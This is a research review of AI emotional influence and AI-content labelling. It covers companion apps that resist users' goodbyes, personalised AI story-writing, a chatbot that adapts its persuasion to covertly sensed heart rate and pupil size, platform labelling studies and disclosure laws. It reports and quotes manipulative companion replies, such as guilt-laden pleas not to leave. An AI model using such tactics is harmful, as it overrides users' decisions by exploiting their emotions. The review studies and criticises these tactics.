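The makers of companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, earn money from subscriptions and advertising, so they have a reason to keep users engaged. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app and said goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4 per cent of conversations on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

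The audit cannot show how the apps came to do this. A company might have written clingy replies into its model's instructions or trained the model to keep people in the app longer. The models might also have learned this behavior from romantic fiction.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered the goodbye with a scripted message, and people could leave at once or keep chatting.

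| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Saying that it was too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

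All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the friendly goodbye did. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed that the hint raised curiosity (68 versus 52 out of 100 after a long chat) but not enjoyment (57 versus 58). The hint worked equally well after five or 15 minutes of chatting.

These differences probably overstate the power of emotion, because a question or an unfinished thought invites a reply in a way that a friendly goodbye doesn't. Many people answered out of politeness, and in a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. A harmless question such as "Any plans for tonight?", which also invites an answer, would have been a better comparison. But the participants had only just met Jessie, and guilt might matter much more to someone who has confided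 in a companion every night for a year.

In a further experiment with 1,137 people, all five replies seemed more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The plea not to leave made people much more inclined to stop using the app (70 out of 100, compared with 46 for the neutral goodbye), but the hint did not (43). The hint, which kept people in the app longest, therefore carried the least risk for the company. This creates a bad incentive if the company tests replies and keeps the profitable ones.

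An AI label would not have helped anyone in these experiments, because the researchers told participants from the start that they would be talking to an AI companion.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Personalisation could make an appeal stronger by connecting it to what someone already cares about, but the evidence is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes four studies with 1,788 participants in which personalised ChatGPT messages were more influential than generic ones. In Hackenburg's much larger experiments, giving chatbots information about the person increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Those chatbots used the information to choose arguments, but a chatbot can also use it to write a story with the reader as the main character.

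In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write stories in which an event affects their own lives. People first answer questions about their lives. The system then writes an opening, predicts the event's consequences and plans a plot. The person continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words to accept or ignore. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another experiment, with 894 people, those using the system wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

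In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by experts on the same issue, and the other used the same writing system for an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with the expert story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels close to one's own life | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
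| Satellite attacks feel close to one's own life | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness are consistent but not very surprising, because one question asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, and they had just spent six minutes doing so. The effects on policy support matter more, but they were large only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The two experiments also measured policy support with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

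Neither comparison isolates personalisation. The expert story on science funding was about a girl whose cancer treatment had worked, so it differed from the 14-month wait in plot and mood as well as in its main character. Isolating it would require some people to write about the same wait happening to a stranger. Everyone answered immediately afterwards, so the effects may not have lasted.

Most of the emotion came from the participants rather than the AI. Users in early tests had objected when the system described feelings they didn't have, so the researchers instructed it not to describe feelings. It suggested details about streets, kitchens and training grants, and participants added words such as "worried" and "panic". Accepting more of its suggestions was not associated with larger effects. A system may therefore be able to stir emotion by describing a situation and letting people react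 to it.

Chu and Liu found that an AI label weakened stories' influence, but the participants in this study knew they were writing with AI, and the effects were about as large among those who disliked AI. Labels may therefore do less to weaken the influence of stories that people partly wrote themselves. The same method could make an invented danger feel close, because whoever runs the system chooses the scenario. However, some participants doubted the details, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

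### Adapting to heartbeats and pupils

A system that reacts in real time has the shortest feedback loop. It generates a sentence, measures the person's response and adjusts the next sentence. Typed replies already allow this, but sensors can add signals that the person never chose to send.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei and colleagues had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor the instructions. The researchers did not mention this use of the sensors until halfway through.

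Before they were told, people rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (3.75 against 2.33, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Even with 24 people, this difference is unlikely to be chance. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the body data and 12 of 46 without it. The average extra shift was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the true effect could be substantial or close to zero.

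The researchers always supplied the data and the instructions together, so either could have mattered. The results therefore don't establish that the chatbot read people's emotions and exploited them. When it had both, about 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent otherwise, so it may have seemed more persuasive just because it made firmer statements. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would help settle this. If it persuaded people just as well, it could not have been responding to their bodies.

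After the researchers told people about the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. The chatbot's effect on opinions showed no clear matching fall. The experiment can't establish that disclosure changes what people say about a persuader, or that it fails to protect them from it, though the results seem to suggest both.

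The first difficulty is that the informed conversations always came last, because people can't forget what they have been told. By then the participants were more tired and more used to the chatbot, and they were discussing different topics. Ratings dropped suddenly at the halfway point rather than gradually, which makes growing fatigue a less likely explanation. But disclosure came at the same point in the session for everyone, so it remains only one possible cause. Telling a random half of the participants at the start would separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of order.

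The sample is also too small to show that disclosure had no effect on opinions. Each combination of sensing and disclosure had at most 24 conversations, and opinions did not change in nearly half of the conversations overall, so the study could easily have missed a useful protective effect. The disclosure gave people little information. One participant knew that the chatbot was using body signals but did not know how. Wei and colleagues recommend a continuous indicator of when a system is using such data, and a way to turn off that use without losing the service.

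### When moving someone becomes manipulation

A definition of manipulation has to allow for people who want to be moved. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) provide most of such a definition in *Affective AI Safety*, although their main concept is harm. They call a system unsafe when, in normal use, it causes harm by inferring, optimising or influencing emotions, so influence alone is not enough. The harm can be to someone's wellbeing or to their emotional autonomy, for example when the system shapes their feelings until these no longer reflect their own history and values. De Freitas's team adds the idea of overriding a person's intention by exploiting an emotional vulnerability.

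Together these suggest a working definition in which content moves people when it changes what they feel, and manipulates them when it uses a feeling to get around their judgement or override their choice, by exploiting a weakness instead of giving them a reason.

A sad song passes this test because the listener wants the sadness and the song isn't steering them away from any decision. Hiding that AI made the song may deceive the listener about its origin, but that is a separate wrong. A streaming service that plays the song could still fail the test. Suppose the service learned that miserable people listen longer and kept choosing songs that made them feel worse. Its selection would be manipulative even if no single song was. Ifländer and colleagues stress that such harm accumulates, so checking one output at a time will miss it.

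A charity appeal is harder to classify because it is meant to change what someone does. If a sick child exists and a donation would help, pity is a reasonable response to the facts. Chen, Greschner and colleagues make the same point about fear, which is justified if the house is burning. The appeal becomes manipulative if the charity invents the child, exaggerates what the money can do, or targets parents who have just lost a child because they will find it hardest to refuse. An AI label on the photograph could reveal that the child is not real, but it would not address the exaggeration or the targeting.

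A chatbot that begs a user not to leave is being manipulative. The user has already decided to go, and the plea offers no reason to reconsider except guilt over a need that somebody scripted. This is true even if the plea doesn't work, or if it keeps people talking because they are annoyed. But delaying someone's exit is not always manipulative. If a user has hinted at suicide and then says goodbye, a chatbot that asks whether they are safe is responding to a real risk, and the user can still leave.

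A model may learn a manipulative tactic in training without anyone having intended it. Intent matters for blame, but it makes less difference to the person affected, and researchers on deceptive design often leave it out of their definitions. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) uses a definition that covers any interface that manipulates information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) similarly defines a class of designs that exploit people's impulse to look after relationships. If a definition required intent, a company could train a model to increase engagement, avoid looking at how the model did so, and deny having manipulated anyone.

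## Labels in advertising and on platforms

In most label experiments, researchers put the label where participants were likely to see it. On a social media platform, somebody first has to apply the label, and it has to survive when people repost the content. Viewers then have to notice it and believe it before it can change their response. Losses at each step multiply:

share of viewers informed = share of posts labelled × share of labels in plain view × share of viewers who notice × share who believe the label

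The formula is a simplification, because it treats the steps as independent.

### From upload to label

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether platforms label AI content automatically. In September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. Although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark that free tools could detect, the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17.

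These were easy cases, because nobody had tried to remove the marks. The researchers also searched the platforms for words such as "flood" and "war" and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They found 43 realistic fakes, and 14 of them (33 per cent) carried a platform label. With so few fakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 48 per cent. The researchers could count only the fakes they recognised, so the sample probably leaves out the most convincing ones.

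When the researchers downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had stripped most of the marks, although Google's and OpenAI's tools could still recognise some files. Only TikTok consistently added a mark recording its own label. When someone saves a labelled video from a platform other than TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the label is therefore often lost and the next platform has fewer marks to detect.

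Some labels are also hard to find because Instagram and YouTube place them only in the post's description, one or two taps away. In the full collection of 10,722 posts, 60 per cent of Instagram's labels and 82 per cent of YouTube's were directly visible. On Instagram and TikTok, roughly 40 per cent of labels came from the people who posted the content. They may have the same reasons not to disclose their use of AI as people who send AI-written emails.

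### Noticing a label

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) asked 774 German adults to read a short text about diets, food supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all three texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. About half of the readers saw a sentence directly below the text saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Only 41.5 per cent of these readers later recalled that the text had mentioned a source, and 35 per cent could identify it as ChatGPT or AI.

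Readers who saw an informational text labelled as AI-generated rated its trustworthiness at 5.21 out of 7, against 5.38 among those who saw no label. That difference (*d* = 0.14) could be due to chance, and the label had no reliable effect on interest, understanding, willingness to share the information or intention to act on it. These averages fit the title of PsyPost's report, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026), but most readers apparently hadn't noticed the label.

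If a label affects only the people who take it in, its effect on them is the overall effect divided by their share of the group. Here that is 0.14 / 0.35, or a *d* of 0.4. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall effect ran from −0.01 to 0.28, so the effect on readers who took in the label could be anywhere from roughly zero to about 0.8. Readers rated the text and summarised it for a friend before answering the question about its source, so some may have noticed the label and then forgotten it. If so, more than 35 per cent noticed it, and the effect on them was smaller than 0.4.

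Readers who recalled a source were less willing to share the text than those who did not (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). This comparison is weaker evidence because people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the source, and they may be choosier about what they share anyway.

A label can also get lost when people retell what they have read in their own words, and a watermark in the original will not carry over. König and colleagues asked all participants to draft a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend. Of the 569 people who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI, some of them to explain why they distrusted the information.

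Paid survey participants may skim more than people looking for dietary advice, but people scrolling through a feed skim too. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* argues that people will stop noticing labels once they appear everywhere. That is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with a single short text. They would need to follow the same people for weeks, labeling many posts for some and few for others.

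### Which designs work

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs in an experiment with 911 people. Each participant looked at eight images, either with one of the designs or with no label. All ten designs made people more likely to believe that AI had made or altered the images. The words "Made with AI" in the bottom right corner had the largest effect (*d* = 0.45), and the same words above the image with a small diamond icon had almost as large an effect (*d* = 0.42). Labels with the word "deepfake" confused some people, who were unsure whether it meant AI or ordinary photo editing.

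People gave their highest trust ratings, 3.44 out of 5, to a label that used Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording how an image was made and edited. The other designs scored between 3.00 and 3.35. But the label was one of the weaker designs at telling people that AI was involved, and some participants said it had too much to read. The trust result is also open to doubt. After the researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about what the label said, only 62 people remained in that group, compared with 81 to 98 in the others. If more people misread the detailed label, those who remained would have been unusually careful readers.

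The experiment found almost no change in how likely people said they were to interact with the images. The figures below combine political and entertainment images.

| Stated likelihood (1–5) | No label | Any label |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Commenting | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Sharing | 2.04 | 2.11 |

These scores were already close to 1, the lowest possible answer, so a label could not make people much less willing to like or comment on the pictures. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how labels affect posts that people enjoy, such as a touching video from a creator they follow.

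Labels can also warn that content may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels about how content was made with labels about the harm it might do. Using mock Facebook posts, they found that "AI-generated" lowered belief in the depicted events by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. But Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading" in Germany, where each lowered belief by about 0.27. "Misleading" may be too mild to add much, or people may treat any label as a reason for caution, whatever its wording.

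People usually believe a label once they notice it, so wrong labels are a problem. Gamage and colleagues report that labels on real images led people to think AI had made them. By a generous count, about 92 per cent of participants in the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues accepted the label they saw.

With these figures, the formula gives a rough estimate of how many viewers a label informs. If a platform labels 33 per cent of realistic fakes, 60 per cent of the labels are in plain view, 35 per cent of viewers notice them and 92 per cent of those believe them, only about 6 per cent of viewers learn that they are looking at a fake. The 35 per cent figure is for a sentence below a text, and a label on an image may be easier to see. If 88 per cent of viewers noticed the label, as in most groups in Todasco and Cesare's story experiment, about 16 per cent would learn that they were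 looking at a fake.

### Clicks and video ads

Patil and Rice studied AI disclosure in advertising in *Is that your best effort?*, published in the Journal of Business Research in June 2026. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, their eight studies, which combined data from Meta with experiments, found that disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates (the share of people shown an ad who click on it) by 2.23 percentage points.

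The size of that loss depends on the rate before disclosure, which MediaCat does not give. An advertiser would lose about a ninth of its clicks if the rate fell from 20 to 17.77 per cent, but more than half if it fell from 4 to 1.77 per cent. The figure cannot apply to every ad, because an ad that only 1 per cent of viewers click cannot lose 2.23 points. MediaCat also does not make clear whether the figure comes from Meta's data or from the experiments. The source matters because advertisers who choose to disclose AI use may make different ads from those who do not.

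Patil and Rice found that disclosing that an ad was AI-made led people to think less effort had gone into it and to assume that the product was of low quality. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker for ads that emphasised machine efficiency. This fits the effort explanation better than a general dislike of AI, since an AI-made ad conflicts with a claim of careful handwork but not with a claim of speed.

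By contrast, a test of video ads on 900 Americans found no significant difference between four labels and no label in brand choice, brand attitude, liking for the ad or perceived production quality. MediaScience, an advertising research company, ran the test with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and MediaPET.ai, a platform for AI video. TV Technology's *Study* names no separate funder, but MediaScience developed MediaPET.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that labels do no harm.

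They also measured how many people realised that the content was AI-generated. TV Technology presents these figures as ad memory scores, but ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports them as awareness of AI. ContentGrip must be right, because the figures match the 28 and 36 per cent increases in awareness that TV Technology reports elsewhere in the same article.

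| Label | Viewers aware of AI |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Icon throughout the ad | 38% |
| Text in seconds 4 to 6 | 40% |
| Text in the first 3 seconds | 46% |
| Text throughout the ad | 49% |

Even the most effective label raised awareness by only 13 percentage points, so few viewers can have learned from it that AI made the ad. If the researchers split the sample evenly, each group had 180 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (*d*). For 13 per cent of viewers to shift a whole group's average by that much, their own ratings would have to fall by more than two standard deviations. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how people react to an ad once a label has informed them that AI made it. It suggests that a small label on a well-made ad does the advertiser little harm, partly because so many people miss it. Viewers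 preferred the icon to any other label, although it was the least effective at informing them.

Other evidence suggests that a label hurts an ad more when people notice it. *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research in which people said they were less likely to buy food when its picture carried an AI label. They thought the image less authentic and expected the food to taste different, and the difference grew when the food cost more. The purchases were imagined, so the effect on restaurant orders could be smaller. But people have a sensible reason to hesitate when they learn that the pictured dish never existed, because a picture of food is partly evidence about the meal.

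A label might also weaken an ad simply by distracting people. In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) recorded biometric signals and found that labels caught viewers' eyes early and drew attention away from the persuasive parts of the ad. Wording that implied more automation hurt attitudes and perceived authenticity more, and showing the disclosure before the ad strengthened these effects. To separate distraction from the effect of learning that AI was used, researchers could put an equally prominent but irrelevant notice, such as the ad's running time, in the same place.

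### Likes and emotional posts

The best evidence from everyday use comes from TikTok, where posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes than comparable posts without one. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a summary by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications, reports this finding from a study in the Journal of Consumer Research. Posts that disclose AI use may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not match, such as originality, but the same project included eight preregistered experiments.

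Those experiments suggest that people assume a creator who used AI put in less work, and feel less connected to the creator as a result. When the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, which sound harder to use than a generic AI tool, people assumed more effort and the loss of connection disappeared. Similarly, in a small interview study that MediaCat describes, 18- to 30-year-olds trusted video ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called cheap and lazy. By contrast, in experiments by Raj and colleagues, mentioning a human collaborator did not make a short story more appealing. People may care more about a creator's effort when they follow that person than when they are reading a story by a stranger.

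Disclosing AI use seems to reduce engagement more for emotional content than for rational content, according to a study in Electronic Markets reported by Sherlock Communications. The study is one of the few direct comparisons of the two, and its result fits the difference between labelled stories and labelled policy arguments. However, lower engagement may not mean less emotional effect or persuasion, because people can be moved or persuaded by a post without clicking "like".

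Advertising bodies want to limit labels to content that could deceive people. According to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, the Interactive Advertising Bureau treats synthetic humans as the clearest case for a label and exempts minor changes to backgrounds and sound. Public opinion is broadly similar. In MediaScience's survey, 60 per cent of people wanted a label when AI simulates humans, but only 28 per cent wanted one for music. Music is often meant to stir feeling, so a rule based on these preferences would leave out some of an ad's most emotional parts.

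### Effects on unlabelled content

Labeling some posts can make unlabeled ones seem more trustworthy, because viewers may assume that a fake would have carried a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by showing 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. Participants rated whether each depicted event had happened, on a scale the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

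In one experiment, labelling an AI image lowered belief in it by about 0.09, while seeing labels on other images raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.019. Belief in unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, which made people's judgements more accurate. Belief in unlabelled AI images, where an increase would be harmful, rose by 0.011, but this could be due to chance. The difference between these two increases could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that unlabelled AI images are unaffected.

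These estimates allow a rough check on whether partial labelling backfires. If a platform labels a share *c* of its AI images, average belief in AI images changes by:

−0.09*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

When *c* exceeds about 17 per cent, the result is negative, meaning that people believe fakes less on average. The 33 per cent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found is above that threshold. But the experiment labelled half of the AI images, and the spillover may be weaker when labels are rarer, or stronger when people think that platforms catch everything. Even if average belief falls, the unlabelled two-thirds of a platform's fakes may include the most dangerous ones, and a small increase in belief in those could matter more than a large decrease in belief in harmless ones.

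One remedy is to label authentic content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with fact-checking warnings on headlines, adding "Verified" labels cancelled the spillover. Mitrevska and colleagues also argue for labelling human-made content alongside AI content. However, platforms would need a reliable way to verify that content is human-made, because a false "human-made" label would greatly help someone pass off a fake.

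Suspicion can also spread to real photographs. In August 2026, the Nielsen Norman Group, which studies how people use websites, published a comparison of AI images and stock photographs. *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, reports that the study found no difference in trust between the two until viewers suspected AI, and that suspicion then lowered trust even when the photograph was real. One participant dismissed a picture of real people as "fake/AI generated", although the researchers had asked only about trust in the company behind the web page. The suspicion may not have caused all the distrust, because someone who already doubts a company may look harder for signs of fakery.

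Viewers have reason to trust an unlabelled photograph if they think platforms label nearly every fake, and to doubt it if they know that fakes are common and labels are patchy. Clark and Lewandowsky found such doubt in people given a general warning about deepfakes, who were less convinced by a genuine confession. Photographers and charities that use real pictures therefore have an interest in how completely platforms label AI images, even though they have nothing to disclose.

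### Labelling and recommendations on Deezer

Real platforms often do more than add a label, which makes the label's own effect hard to measure. The music streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer labels these tracks but also keeps them out of its recommendations.

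The gap between uploads and streams is weak evidence that listeners avoid labelled AI music, because people rarely play tracks they have not come across. Much of the gap would probably exist without either measure, since new uploads compete with decades of familiar songs and most music by unknown artists attracts few listeners, whether or not it is made with AI. Fraud also inflates the share of streams. Deezer says that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so real people chose this music even less often than that share suggests.

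Deezer could test the label's effect by showing it to a random half of listeners while recommending the same songs, including AI tracks, to everyone. Comparing how often the two groups skipped, replayed and saved the AI tracks would show whether being told that AI made a song changes what listeners do. A further group that saw labels but got no AI recommendations would show how much of the current policy's effect comes from the labels and how much from excluding AI tracks from recommendations.

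## Disclosure law and the reasons for disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to tell people about several uses of AI. Some rules apply to *providers*, who develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, and others to *deployers*, who use the systems professionally. The table summarises the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

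| Duty | Who has it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Tell people that a system is recognising their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | Some uses in fighting crime |
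| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter rule for evidently artistic or fictional works |
| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and somebody takes editorial responsibility for |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, explain how to apply these duties. A chatbot's provider can skip the notice only if there is almost no doubt that users are talking to AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but companion apps will probably need periodic reminders because their users may become emotionally attached.

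Support services that mix human and AI replies must identify the AI ones, unless a person properly reviews and sends them. A general statement that the website uses AI is not enough, so a service probably can't just say that a reply may come from a person or from AI, although that notice might preserve most of the comfort people get from the replies.

The rule on emotion recognition covers systems that infer feelings or intentions from biometric data. It would probably apply to the headset that tracked heart rate and pupil size during arguments with a chatbot, but not to a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words alone. The rule doesn't require deployers to say why they are reading people's emotions, so users could learn that a headset tracks their feelings without learning that a chatbot uses the readings to persuade them. Data protection law may require deployers to say more.

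The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented child can count as a deepfake.

AI-written text on politics, health or another matter of public interest needs no label if somebody takes editorial responsibility for it and a person with relevant knowledge reviews it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. This exception spares reviewed health advice the loss of credibility that an AI label can cause, but readers who care whether AI wrote an article may never find out.

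### Deadlines and the Code of Practice

Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A deepfake made before August does not need a label, but an AI-written article that a website generated in July and published in September does, unless an exception applies.

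Article 50 does not specify what a label should look like, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does. The Code includes an icon with the letters "AI" and the word "generated" or "modified". People must be able to see the label without tapping anything, so a notice hidden in a post's description would not qualify. Under the Code, audio deepfakes must normally begin with a short spoken disclaimer. In user tests for the Code, labels with explicit words were clearer and easier to notice, which is consistent with the advertising test in which an icon informed the fewest viewers.

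For machine-readable marks, the Code usually requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The watermark may survive when a platform strips the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), which includes many condolence notes and companion-app messages, needs neither.

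By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not Suno or Stability AI, the maker of Stable Audio. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they comply.

### Can a label leave enjoyment intact?

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". This is a problem if people enjoy a work less when they know that AI made it. If the law protected even the pleasure of believing that a human made the work, any label that people noticed could break this rule, but one that nobody noticed would fail the separate requirement that disclosure be clear.

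A more sensible interpretation is that the way the notice is presented must not interfere with the work. A banner across an actor's face would spoil a scene, and a spoken warning in the middle of a song would spoil the song, whatever they said. The wording supports this, since it refers to disclosure "in an appropriate manner". The European Commission's Code accordingly lets cinemas and galleries put the notice on a ticket or leaflet, and lets websites put it beside the picture.

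The Code also mentions end credits, which are hard to reconcile with its requirement that people know by the time they first see the deepfake. End credits would protect enjoyment best. In Agudo's experiment, people who learned after the music that the artist was an AI did not lower their rating of the emotion they had felt. But end credits come too late for someone who would have chosen another film. A notice on the ticket gives them that choice, at some risk to their enjoyment.

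For many works, that risk seems small, because people rate stories and music only modestly lower when they are labeled as AI-made. The rule can therefore be met if it forbids intrusive notices, but not if it requires that nobody be disappointed.

Some of the disappointment may also be reasonable. The European Commission gives digital replicas of dead actors in films as an example of artistic deepfakes. A viewer moved by an actor's "last performance" has been admiring something the actor never did. On Dutton's view of forgery, the label corrects that mistake, and the law has little reason to protect enjoyment that depends on the mistake.

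Content does not qualify for the lighter rule just because it is emotionally powerful. The European Commission excludes realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media, for example. It also says that the ordinary rule applies when a deepfake is both informative and creative.

### Which songs, stories, appeals and letters need a label

The examples below apply Article 50 and the European Commission's guidelines to the kinds of content that the experiments used. They assume that a professional published the songs, books and appeals.

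| Example | Visible label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI instrumental track for studying, in nobody's recognisable style | Probably not | It does not imitate a real artist or event |
| An AI song that imitates a living singer's style | Yes, in the lighter form | The Commission counts such music as an artistic deepfake |
| An AI-written fantasy novel | No | It does not inform the public about a matter of public interest |
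| An AI-written book on climate change that nobody competent has checked | Yes | It does inform the public, without review |
| A charity's AI-written appeal that its staff have fact-checked | No | The charity takes editorial responsibility |
| The same appeal with a realistic AI picture of a sick child | Yes, on the picture | Realistic invented people can count as deepfakes |
| An AI-written condolence letter to a friend | No | The letter is private |
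| A comforting reply that a support service's chatbot sends by itself | Yes | The bereaved person is interacting with AI |

An instrumental track might need a label if its publisher invented a pianist to go with it, because the guidelines also cover false impressions of how content was made. Private individuals can post deepfakes on social media without a label if the use is purely personal, but this exemption does not apply to people who regularly earn money from their posts.

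The law thus requires no label on private letters, although admitting AI use seems to harm the sender most in these letters and readers are least likely to suspect it there. Leaving them out makes sense because enforcing a label on condolence letters would mean inspecting people's correspondence, and a friend who wants to be honest can say more than a standard label could.

### New York, China and Europe's platform law

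The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies only to advertisements. It requires advertisers to disclose any *synthetic performer*, meaning a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as a specific real one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026 and was the first such law in any US state, according to *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (Neumann, 2026). Advertisers are liable only if they actually know about the synthetic performer, and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

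The law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp quotes the law's supporters as arguing that undisclosed synthetic performers make it harder to separate fact from fiction. But an actor in an advertisement is usually playing a part, so the label mostly corrects the belief that a real person is playing it.

The law also exempts audio advertisements, so a synthetic voice can make a tearful appeal on the radio without disclosure. Charities may be exempt altogether, since the duty applies to businesses that sell property or services. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out that the law names no enforcement authority and leaves unclear whether the penalty applies to each advertisement or each showing.

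The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on services that generate content, platforms and users. The services must add hidden marks to files and keep any required visible or audible label on content that users download. The hidden mark must include the service's name or code and a content number, according to the law firm Linklaters.

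China requires people who post AI content to declare it, as Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains. A Chinese user who posts an AI-written poem about a dead parent would therefore have to disclose that AI wrote it, while a German user would not. Platforms must also check for hidden marks and flag content as suspected AI if they detect signs of AI but find no mark or declaration. This catches some people who don't declare AI content, but it could also put a damaging label on a poem that someone wrote without AI.

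Europe's separate law for platforms, the Digital Services Act, lists measures that very large platforms and search engines may take to reduce risks to society. One option is to prominently mark deceptively realistic images, audio and video, including fakes made without AI.

Under the AI Act, a platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer. The European Commission encourages such platforms to preserve labels and marks but cannot fine a platform under the Act for removing them. This is a serious gap. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms strip most marks, so the audience may see no disclosure even when a provider has complied fully.

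### The ban on harmful manipulation

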